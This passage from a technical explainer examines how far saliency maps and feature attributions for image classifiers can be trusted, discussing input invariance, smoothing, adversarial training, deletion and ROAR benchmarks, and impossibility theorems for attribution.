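A map can also change when the picture stays the same and only the numbers that represent it change. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, add a constant to every input and adjust the network's biases to cancel it out. For example, take a network that computes *f* = 2*x*, with an input of 1. If the developer adds 3 to every input, the input becomes 4, and a bias of −6 brings the score back to where it was:

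| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 4 |
| Network | 2*x* | 2*x* − 6 |
| Score | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 8 |

Kindermans and colleagues propose a requirement called input invariance, under which a saliency map must not change when the input values are shifted in a way that has no effect on the model's predictions. They tested it on handwritten digits with two networks that had the same weights and accuracy (98.3%) and gave the same score for every picture. One took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, but gradient times input did not. Integrated Gradients passed with a black baseline and failed with a baseline of zeros. SmoothGrad passed only when the method it was averaging did.

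Integrated Gradients gives different maps because its baseline stays at 0 when the data shift. In the small example, a baseline of 0 also gives 2 for the original network and 8 for the shifted one. Both are correct, since the shifted network's score is −6 at the baseline and 2 at the input, a difference of 8. But 0 now represents a different picture. If the baseline moves to 3 along with the data, the attribution is 2 again. The digit maps differed for the same reason. Zero means black on a scale from 0 to 1 but white on a scale from −1 to 0, so the two maps compared the digit with opposite backgrounds.

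Gradient times input has no adjustable baseline and always measures from 0, whatever 0 represents, so here the fault is in the method. On the shifted scale, the white strokes of the digit have a value of 0, so the method assigns them no importance and can mark only the background.

A shift that varies from pixel to pixel is a harder case. Kindermans and colleagues added a hand-drawn cat to every digit image and again cancelled it out in the biases. The digit stayed visible and the predictions stayed the same, but gradient times input and Integrated Gradients now showed the cat as the explanation for the digit. A black baseline did not prevent this, because it was uniform and did not include the cat. Adding the cat to the baseline too would have restored the original map.

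Integrated Gradients can always meet the requirement if the user knows how the data were prepared. Someone who receives a trained network without its preparation steps has to guess what zero represents. A cat in the map of a digit is easy to notice, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that the equivalent error would be much harder to spot in a network for sound or language. Normalising the data in a way that undoes the shift also solves the problem for many methods, though they warn that this won't work for every transformation.

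*Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) reports that explanations made by perturbing the input may differ depending on how the developer measures distance between data points, even when the classifiers perform about equally well.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that a model's owner can also alter the model to make its saliency maps misleading while keeping its accuracy.

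### Smoothing the map

If sharp corners make the gradient jump, rounding them should steady it. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with softplus, a function of almost the same shape but with a rounded corner:

softplus(*z*) = (1/β) × log(1 + *e*^(β*z*))

A smaller β makes the corner rounder and proportionally lowers their limit on how far the gradient can turn. They make the replacement only while computing the map, so the model's predictions don't change. With β = 10, the gradients for the two images from the max example are about (0.52, 0.48) and (0.47, 0.52), instead of (1, 0) and (0, 1).

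SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, has almost the same effect. With a noise level of 0.1, it gives about (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53). Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a one-layer network, the softplus gradient is exactly an average of ReLU gradients over noise with a certain bell-shaped distribution. For deeper networks, they only observe that the maps look similar. Softplus takes less computation because it needs only one backward pass.

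Both methods largely restored the original maps of the altered photographs. They also made it harder, though not impossible, for somebody who knew about the smoothing to manipulate the map.

But a stable map is not necessarily informative. As β approaches zero, the slope of softplus approaches 1/2 everywhere, so a network made only of weighted sums and softplus would have the same gradient for every image. No change to the image could alter that map, so it would not explain any particular prediction. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of around 1 works well in practice. They also noticed that gradient maps made with a small β look more like those of guided backpropagation, which is not reassuring because guided backpropagation hardly depends on the class.

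### Training a steadier model

Adversarial training changes the network instead of the map. At each step, a program searches for the small change to a training image that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered image. This is meant to stop imperceptible changes from changing the predicted label, but it also produces clearer gradient maps, in which the structure of the photograph is visible.

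Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain why. A linear classifier with two classes and no bias has a simple measure of robustness, the distance from the image to the nearest point where the label flips:

distance = |*x* · *w*| / length of *w*

For an image (3, 4), the distance is 4 if the gradient *w* is (0, 1) and 5 if it is (3, 4). Five is the maximum, reached only when the gradient points in the same direction as the image or in the opposite direction. A more robust linear classifier therefore has a map that looks more like the image.

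In deep networks, this holds on average but not for every image. Etmann's group fine-tuned an ImageNet network several times, each time with a stronger penalty on large gradients. Such penalties also make networks more robust. The typical similarity between map and image rose with robustness. For handwritten digits, it rose and then levelled off.

Etmann and colleagues warn against equating this similarity with interpretability, partly because the resemblance depends on how the developer encodes the images. The map from a robust network is at least a true gradient, so it shows what the network is sensitive to. A guided backpropagation map also resembles the photograph, but it is not a true gradient.

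Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combined adversarial training with a block that smooths the network's feature maps. After the first convolutional or residual block, the network blurs each feature map slightly, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights and adds the result to the unblurred ones. Bhusal's group trained networks on three sets of images in three ways and compared maps of 1,000 test images per set, all of which the three networks had classified correctly. These are the results for the plain gradient:

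| Images | Training | Accuracy | Sparsity | Output instability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| | Adversarial + smoothing | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| | Adversarial + smoothing | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
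| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial + smoothing | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Sparsity ranges from 0, when every pixel in the map has the same value, to 1, when only one pixel has a nonzero value. Output instability is the largest relative change in the map per unit of change in the class scores, so lower is better. The faithfulness measure is the drop in the model's output when the pixels that the map ranks highest are removed, so higher is better.

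Adversarial training made the maps sparser, and they also changed less when the researchers added random noise to the images. Smoothing improved this stability further. Output instability, however, got worse with adversarial training, and smoothing repaired only part of the damage. It remained worse than with ordinary training on all three sets, for both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. (The paper gives two values for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 with smoothing, 4.36 and 4.16. Only the second would beat ordinary training, at 4.25.)

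The two results on stability may not conflict. Adversarial training makes a network's scores steadier, and output instability divides the change in the map by the change in the scores. If the map changes by 10% while the scores change by 1, the ratio is 0.10. If a robust network's map changes by only 6% while its scores change by 0.5, the ratio is 0.12, which looks worse even though the map changed less.

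Faithfulness mostly held up or improved, but for Integrated Gradients on Fashion MNIST it fell from 0.32 to 0.28. To support their approach, Bhusal and colleagues also derive a limit on how far the map can change in a single-layer network. Like the single-unit calculation by Ghorbani's group, this limit covers changes in the map's strength but not shifts in the location of its highlights.

They then asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps for 20 images, without saying which network had produced each map. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated whether the map gave them enough information to understand the decision, and whether it made them trust the classification:

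| Training | Enough information | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Adversarial + smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 |

In a side-by-side comparison, 58% of the students found the maps from the smoothed network the most comprehensible. One reason was that the map "better matches the object". That is a judgement of plausibility, which can mislead. The students placed more trust in the smoothed networks' classifications because their maps looked better, even though these networks make about twice as many errors as ordinary ones on Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, the source of the images. The smoothed networks withstand deliberate attacks far better, which could be a good reason to trust them, but the students could not have known that from a heatmap.

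### Explaining the model or replacing it

Adversarial training produces a different model, with different weights and different mistakes. On ImageNette, the version with smoothing lost almost 30 percentage points of accuracy. The retrained network's map explains only that network's prediction. If a hospital wants to know why its present network flagged a patient last week, it cannot find out from a retrained network's cleaner map, even when both networks flag the same patient.

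A network's saliency map is hard to separate from its behavior because the gradient is part of that behavior, so a developer who trains for better-looking maps also changes how the network responds to images. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020) trained networks on digits and CIFAR-10 to have gradients that match clean, interpretable maps. The networks became more robust to attacks. The target maps came from networks that were already robust, which may account for some of the gain, although smoother targets improved robustness further.

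Retraining may remove what the developer wanted to find. Noack and colleagues cite the argument that ordinary networks rely partly on features that predict the label but mean nothing to people. If so, the speckle in an ordinary network's map may accurately show what the network used, and adversarial training cleans up the map by teaching the network to use other features. That can be a good reason to deploy the new network, if its users can accept the lower accuracy. A developer who intends to keep the old network should smooth the map instead of retraining.

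## How can one test whether a map marks what the model used?

A saliency map can pass the randomization tests, stay steady under small changes to the image, and still mark parts of the image the network didn't use. Checking for this directly would require knowing which parts it did use, and Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that nobody knows this for a trained network. Researchers therefore test maps indirectly. They either remove what the map marks and see how the predictions change, or build a network that can succeed only by using a feature they have planted.

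### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes an image's patches one at a time, starting with the patch that the map ranks highest, and runs the network after each removal. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. For example, two maps might rank the four patches of an image differently, with these results:

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the order of map A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
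| In the order of map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The usual summary is the area under each curve, divided by the number of steps. Each step counts as the average of the scores before and after it, so map A gets (0.7 + 0.4 + 0.25 + 0.15)/4 = 0.375 and map B gets (0.85 + 0.75 + 0.55 + 0.25)/4 = 0.6. Lower is better, so map A does better on this test. The result depends only on the order of the patches, so a map that puts nearly all the importance on one patch gets the same result as a map that spreads it almost evenly, as long as both rank the patches alike.

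An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the patches, highest-ranked first. The score should rise quickly, so a larger area under the score curve is better. The two tests can disagree because they give the network different images. After one step, the deletion image is missing only the top patch, while the insertion image contains only that patch. If a scan shows the same haze in both lungs, removing one hazy patch may change the score little, while restoring one may be enough for the network to diagnose pneumonia.

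Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object to deletion tests because when either of two features is enough for the prediction, whichever one the test removes first looks useless. Take the function min(1, *x*₁ + 2*x*₂) when both pixels are white. The score is 1 before any deletion, 1 after the first and 0 after the second, whichever pixel is deleted first, so the test cannot tell a good ranking of the pixels from a bad one.

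### Masked images are unlike the training data

The score can also fall because the network was never trained on images with pixels removed. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still in the pictures, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on pictures like these.

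Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), allows for this by training a new network each time:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the pixels that the map ranks highest with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The lower the accuracy, the better the maps were at finding informative pixels. Hooker and colleagues removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each setting. As controls, they removed pixels at random or in the order given by an edge detector, neither of which uses the trained network. These are the accuracies with 90% of the pixels removed, on ImageNet and on sets of bird and food photographs:

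| Pixels removed according to | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random order | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Plain gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 9.2% | 15.7% |

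The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random order, except that guided backpropagation did slightly better when only 10% of the pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. On Birdsnap, removing 90% of the pixels in SmoothGrad's order left an accuracy of 65.0%, almost as high as with nothing removed. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients, did far better than random.

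The three basic methods did poorly partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed value, so a pixel with a strongly negative gradient counted as one of the least important. When they squared the values first, which ranks pixels by magnitude alone, all three methods slightly beat random order. The finding that the methods are worse than random therefore does not apply to maps of absolute values, such as those of Simonyan and colleagues. But slightly beating random order is still weak support for treating a map as an explanation.

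### What retraining tests

ROAR measures the accuracy of a new network, not the one the map is supposed to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not drop, either the removed pixels were uninformative or other pixels contain the same information. They expect to detect this redundancy by removing more pixels until accuracy falls sharply.

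That defence works less well for shortcuts. Suppose a pneumonia network relies on the metal token in the corner of the X-ray, and a faithful map marks it. ROAR removes the token from every X-ray and trains a new network, which can learn to recognise the hospital from other parts of the image. Accuracy hardly changes, so the faithful map scores badly. Zhou, Booth and colleagues make the same objection more generally. If one network uses only feature *x*₁, and a retrained network does equally well with only *x*₂, ROAR wrongly rejects a map that marks *x*₁.

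The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to justify retraining raise a similar problem. They gave a linear model 16 features, only four of which contained information about the label, and ranked the 12 uninformative features as most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these 12, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they began to remove the other four. But all 16 features shared a source of noise, and a model fitted to them can use the 12 to cancel it. For example, if one feature is signal plus noise and another is the noise alone, the best prediction subtracts the second from the first, so the model uses the second feature even though it contains no information about the label by itself. Retraining shows which features contain information about the label, and these are not always the features the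 original model used.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that a map can even get a better ROAR result by losing all information about the model. In their example, an image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label is the colour of the first pixel. A method marks the first pixel for some models and the second for others. Its output is then replaced with a map that marks the first pixel for every model, and so carries no information about any of them. ROAR now always removes the label's only source, so the retrained network can only guess, which is the best possible result for the map.

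Song and colleagues compared blurred and unblurred maps on three sets of photographs, using nine kinds of map (including random order and an edge detector) and three removal levels. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the network, because the blur uses only the map. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the ROAD result in 78 of 81. ROAD is a variant of ROAR designed to avoid some of its biases. The effect was consistent, but many of the individual differences were small.

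The reason seems to be the shape of the holes. When Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph as scattered random pixels, a retrained network still got 71.0% right, compared with 28.2% when they removed a single random rectangle of the same area. A network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but it can't do this when the whole bird is missing. This may also help explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects.

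Grad-CAM's smooth maps may get the same advantage. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports that Grad-CAM clearly beat other methods in a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, while Integrated Gradients did poorly despite satisfying completeness. In another such test, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM slightly outperformed the paper's own method. The researchers suspected smoothness was the cause, smoothed their own maps, and got a result similar to Grad-CAM's.

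ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues had to train 1,350 networks to test 18 kinds of map at five levels on three image sets, with five networks for each combination. And because ROAR evaluates a method across a whole dataset, it can't show whether the map of one patient's X-ray is right.

### Planting the answer

To get ground truth, Zhou, Booth and colleagues created a task in which they knew what the network had to use. They collected photographs of similar-looking birds, such as two species of tern, and gave each photograph a new label by tossing a coin, so the birds contained no information about the labels. They then altered every photograph with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark, and left the others alone. A network that ignores the watermark will be right about half the time, so one that is right more than 95% of the time must use it.

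The coin toss makes the answer certain. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had already trained networks for which they knew how the importance of certain features differed, and found that some methods tend to mark unimportant features as important. But a network may not use a feature even if it predicts the label perfectly. Zhou, Booth and colleagues checked an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. A network trained on it did well with the background alone, with the animal alone, and with both, so nobody could say that a correct map had to mark the background.

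They tried five alterations: a watermark, a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour and a stripe of noise. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For each of these 70, they calculated the share of the map's total absolute value that fell where the alteration could appear. A correct map should put nearly 100% there, even for photographs without a watermark, because the network can also use its absence.

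None of the five methods tested (plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close to 100%. SHAP was best, with an average of 69%, but the altered area covered 40% of the image on average, so an evenly bright map would have scored 40%. The methods often found a watermark more easily than the lack of one. As the networks became more accurate during training, they had to rely more on the alteration, but only SHAP's maps of watermarks clearly reflected this. The methods were no better at detecting less visible alterations, which are the kind a developer is most likely to need a map to find.

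The share of total value is a strict measure. Suppose a watermark covers 2% of an image, and each of its pixels is ten times as bright in the map as each pixel elsewhere. A reader would notice the watermark at once, but it would account for only about 17% of the total value (0.2/(0.2 + 0.98)). A low share therefore shows that the map assigns importance to pixels the network didn't need, but it doesn't show that a person would miss the watermark.

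Planted features are also simpler than most of what a network learns from real photographs, so a method that finds a watermark could still miss a subtle difference in texture. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a method that misses a feature the network had to use cannot be relied on to find similar features. Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers first train a network that must use a known feature and check that their chosen method highlights it.

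A map that matches the boxes people drew around an object, or a radiologist's marks, does not necessarily mark what the model used. If the network recognises a boat by the water around it, a faithful map will mark the water outside the box and score poorly. Agreement with people is therefore evidence that a map is plausible to them. Poolpol and colleagues found that every class-specific method they tested marked the lesion in one malignant breast scan, though the methods' average results in deletion tests ranged from 0.336 to 0.447 (lower is better).

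### How reliable are the measures?

Deletion tests give exact-looking scores that depend on choices unrelated to the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues studied this with a network that classified 86% of new CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. They compared four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 pictures, removing up to 100 of each picture's 1,024 pixels.

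Replacing the removed pixels with the average colour put gradient times input first, while using random colours put SHAP first. Removing the least important pixels first, so that a good map should keep the score high, reversed the ranking. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes shares of the score back through the layers, did best, and gradient times input did worst. An edge detector gives low values to large areas of even colour, and painting over these with the average colour removes little that the network needs. Insertion tests can have the same fault, because restoring the most important pixels first produces the same images as removing the least important first, in reverse order, provided the blank colour is the same.

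Tomsett and colleagues also tested whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order from one picture to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every picture and 0 if it is random. Researchers often treat rankings with an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha for any version of any measure was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 when they left out the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently.

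With 10,000 pictures, the average results were still precise enough for a developer to use in choosing a method for this network. But the method with the best average may do worse than another on any single picture, so a good benchmark result is weak evidence about the one map a user is looking at.

Different measures of faithfulness also barely agreed with each other. One measure removes a single pixel at a time and correlates the fall in the score with the pixel's value in the map. Its correlation with the deletion measure, across pictures, ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the plain gradient. Two versions of the deletion measure that differed only in the replacement colour had correlations of just 0.57 to 0.77. These figures come from one network and very small pictures, and Tomsett and colleagues present them to show that such measures can be unreliable, not to estimate how unreliable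 they usually are.

In a 2026 study of breast MRI scans, Poolpol and colleagues also found that results depended on what replaced the deleted pixels. The table shows the average area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines a transformer's attention weights from all layers with gradients for the class.

| Replacement for removed patches | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
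|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| The scan's lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| None (patches blocked inside the attention steps) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

The black value lay far outside the range of intensities in the test scans. Black patches lowered the network's confidence quickly wherever they were, so random order did almost as well as the best maps. Blocking the patches inside the network adds no such unusual values to the image, and with this method the gap between Grad-CAM and random order grew from 0.008 to 0.176. Poolpol and colleagues also report that the ranking of the two best methods depends on the replacement. This is weaker evidence, because the two methods differ by at most 0.010 and their confidence intervals overlap.

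In the same study, Poolpol and colleagues warn against comparing maps made for one class with attention maps, which are the same for every class. When they averaged Grad-CAM over the three possible diagnoses, its area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 of a plain attention map. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from being computed for a specific class.

Researchers who apply these models now often report several checks together. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) test their Grad-CAM maps with deletion, insertion and weight randomization, and conclude that the checks confirm that their network follows the signing hand. This is much better evidence than a heatmap alone, but "confirm" is too strong, because deletion and insertion scores can change with the colour of the mask. The model's accuracy also fell from 96.37% to 85.18%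 on people it had not seen, which suggests that it learned something about individual signers as well.

### Optimising the test itself

If a benchmark rewards a quick rise in the model's score during the insertion test, a program can search for the order of patches that produces one. A greedy search starts with an empty image, tries every patch, keeps the one that raises the score most, and repeats this with the rest. With 64 patches, it runs the network about 4,000 times per image. Because it chooses one patch at a time, it can miss two patches that matter only together.

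TRACE, a method by Gu and colleagues, improves the greedy search by giving it a better starting point. It tries many random groups of patches, keeps those with the highest scores, and draws the next groups mostly from the patches in them. The greedy search then continues from the best group. With CLIP ViT-L/14, a network trained to match pictures with text, the average insertion result for correctly classified images rose from 0.8431 to 0.8679.

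For two other networks, the deletion results got worse at the same time:

| Network | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN101 | Greedy | 0.6677 | 0.0462 |
| CLIP RN101 | TRACE, then greedy | 0.6852 | 0.0718 |
| ResNet-101 | Greedy | 0.8407 | 0.1301 |
| ResNet-101 | TRACE, then greedy | 0.8478 | 0.1420 |

Gu and colleagues emphasise insertion and call their results a new state of the art in faithful attribution. But their search maximises the network's score on partly empty images, which is what the insertion test measures, so a high insertion result is hardly independent evidence. Deletion is a better check because the search did not optimise it, and on that test the maps became less faithful. The search may also find groups of patches that score highly only because the network behaves oddly when most of the image is missing.

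TRACE can also correct wrong answers from models that combine images with text. Showing the model only the image patches TRACE selected corrected 255 of 270 answers from one model and 288 of 300 from another. This is useful, and it shows that the patches can lead to the right answer, but it doesn't explain why the model first answered wrongly, when it could see those same patches along with the rest of the image.

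### When methods disagree

Developers often run more than one method on the same prediction and get different results. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists about what they count as disagreement and used their answers to define measures of it. Of those interviewed, 84% said they encountered the problem in their daily work.

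One simple measure of disagreement is how many of their top features two explanations share. If two maps each mark five patches and have three in common, they agree on 60%. That percentage doesn't show whether the maps rank the three patches in the same order, or whether they agree on which patches raise the score and which lower it.

Practitioners had little to help them decide which explanation to trust. Krishna and colleagues list evaluation measures that could identify the reliable explanation as a task for future research. The results of Tomsett and colleagues suggest this will be hard, because existing measures also disagree with one another. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that different explanation methods agree about it more often. This gives developers fewer conflicting explanations, but it changes the model being explained. Methods can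 also agree for a bad reason, as DeconvNet and guided backpropagation can because both partly copy the image.

Two methods can also disagree when both are correct. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients disagree about the two white pixels because the plain gradient describes the effect of small changes to the image, while Integrated Gradients describes the effect of the difference from the baseline. A developer can often resolve such a disagreement by deciding which of the two they want to know. If two methods are meant to measure the same thing, a dry run with a planted feature can show which one finds it, at least for features of that kind.

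## What can a map prove about a model's behaviour?

Benchmarks compare methods by their average results over many images, but someone with a single map usually wants to draw a conclusion about one model, for example that brightening a patch of an X-ray would raise the model's pneumonia score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that with many popular methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, such conclusions can be no better than guesses.

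### A map as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading a map as a hypothesis test. The reader has a claim about the model, such as "raising this feature raises the score", looks at the attributions and answers yes or no. The simplest rule is to answer yes when the feature's attribution is positive, but the proof covers every rule, including rules that use the whole map. Two numbers describe how good a rule is:

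- Sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when the claim is true.
- Specificity is the probability of answering no when the claim is false.

Sensitivity and specificity are averages over patients in medicine, but here each is the lowest value over all the models that the reader considers possible. A reader who ignores the map and answers yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. These add up to 1, as they do for any rate of guessing, whereas the sum for a perfect test is 2.

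The theorem has three assumptions. The method must be complete, meaning its attributions add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline (for SHAP, the average score). It must also be linear, meaning the attributions for a sum of two functions are the sums of their attributions. The class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that change direction close to the input, a condition neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, sensitivity and specificity can't add up to more than 1, whatever rule the reader uses.

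### Two functions with the same attribution

Two functions of one variable illustrate the idea of the proof. The first is *f*(*x*) = *x*. The second, *g*, rises with slope 1.5 until it reaches 1.2 at *x* = 0.8, then falls with slope −1. A network can compute *g* with two ReLUs, as 1.5 × ReLU(*x*) − 2.5 × ReLU(*x* − 0.8).

| | *f* | *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the baseline, *x* = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score at the input, *x* = 1 | 1 | 1 |
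| Integrated Gradients attribution | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at the input | 1 | −1 |
| Score after raising *x* to 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

With only one feature, completeness forces the attribution to be 1 for both functions. A reader who sees this attribution must therefore answer yes with the same probability *p* for both. The sensitivity is at most *p*, because raising *x* raises *f*, and the specificity is at most 1 − *p*, because raising *x* lowers *g*, so their sum is at most 1. Knowing the score as well doesn't help, since both functions score 1 at the input.

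The argument extends to more features because Integrated Gradients is linear. Suppose the same function of a second pixel is added to both *f* and *g*. Integrated Gradients assigns zero attribution to a pixel that a function ignores, so the first pixel's attributions are both still 1, and the second pixel's are also equal. The two models now have identical maps but respond in opposite ways to the first pixel.

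SHAP compares the score with its average over the data, so it can distinguish this particular *g* from *f*. If *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, *f* averages 0.5 and *g* averages 0.7. But *g* would also average 0.5 if we changed it slightly, so that it stayed at 0 until *x* = 1/3, rose in a straight line to 1.2 at *x* = 0.8, and then fell as before. SHAP would then give both functions 0.5 at *x* = 1, and Integrated Gradients would still give both 1.

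### Shortcuts and recourse

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two practical tasks besides describing how the score changes near the input. One is checking whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as the metal token on an X-ray. An attribution of zero doesn't rule this out. If a score rises from 0 to 0.5 as a pixel brightens halfway to white and then falls back to 0, Integrated Gradients gives a white pixel an attribution of zero, although the score depends on the pixel's brightness throughout. Conversely, the two white pixels in the saturated function min(1, *x*₁ + 2*x*₂) have attributions of 1/3 and 2/3, although slightly darkening either one doesn't change the score.

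According to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025), practitioners typically average a feature's absolute SHAP values over the whole dataset and discard the feature if the average is small. Averaging over many inputs is safer than relying on one map, because a pixel with an attribution of zero when it is white may have a large one when it is grey.

The second task is recourse, telling a person what to change to get a different decision. Suppose *x* is an applicant's number of credit accounts divided by ten, and a lender's model scores it with either *f* or *g*. An applicant with ten accounts gets an attribution of 1 under either function. Opening an eleventh account would raise the score to 1.1 under *f* and lower it to 0.9 under *g*. The attribution correctly compares ten accounts with none, but the applicant wants to know what opening one more would do.

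### How far the theorem reaches

This result is a worst case. For every model that behaves one way, a rich class of models contains another with the same attributions and the opposite behaviour, but the proof doesn't show that training tends to produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider functions drawn at random, and prove that the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, so the sign is informative in some of these settings, but even a 25% error rate is high for a decision about one patient or one loan.

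They also ran experiments and present the results as ROC curves. A ROC curve shows how sensitivity and false alarms change together as the reader requires a larger attribution before answering yes, and guessing gives a diagonal line. The paper doesn't give the areas under the curves, so the experiments show less clearly than the proof how much a map improves on guessing.

The theorem doesn't cover many popular maps because they aren't complete. The plain gradient isn't complete, since completeness would require an attribution of 1 for *g*, and the gradient at the input is −1. Gradient times input and SmoothGrad aren't complete either. Ordinary Grad-CAM also isn't complete, because it averages gradients, drops negative values and usually rescales what is left, so the proof can't be used to judge whether a Grad-CAM map is reliable.

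*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls completeness overly restrictive and would keep only linearity, building attributions for complicated functions from those for simple ones. The theorem doesn't apply to a method that gives up completeness, but someone still has to prove what the new attributions show about the model.

Complete methods such as Integrated Gradients can prove some things about a model's behaviour. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the image, so if a pixel gets a nonzero attribution, the score must respond to that pixel somewhere on the path. That point may be a half-black blend unlike any real photograph. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) shows that if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its value in the input never lowers the score, the attributions can't be negative. A negative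 attribution therefore proves that the change in that feature pulls the score down somewhere on the path, although the score may still rise overall. With the score 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, for example, turning two black pixels white together raises the score steadily from 0 to 1, but the second pixel gets an attribution of −1.

### What the plain gradient proves

A positive gradient proves that raising the feature slightly raises the score. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the plain gradient gives the right answer within some neighbourhood of the input, but they don't give its size. The neighbourhood can be small. For the function *g* at *x* = 0.79, the gradient is 1.5 and the score is 1.185. Raising *x* by 0.01 raises the score to 1.2, but raising it by 0.05 lowers the score to 1.16, because *g* has started to fall by then.

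If the gradient is positive, with value *s*, and changes by at most β per unit of brightness, the score keeps rising as the pixel brightens by at least *s*/β. With a gradient of 2 and a β of 100, this is 0.02 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 5 of the usual 255 steps. A ReLU network has no such β because its gradient jumps whenever a ReLU switches. The gradient's sign is then guaranteed only up to the nearest switch, which may be less than one brightness step away.

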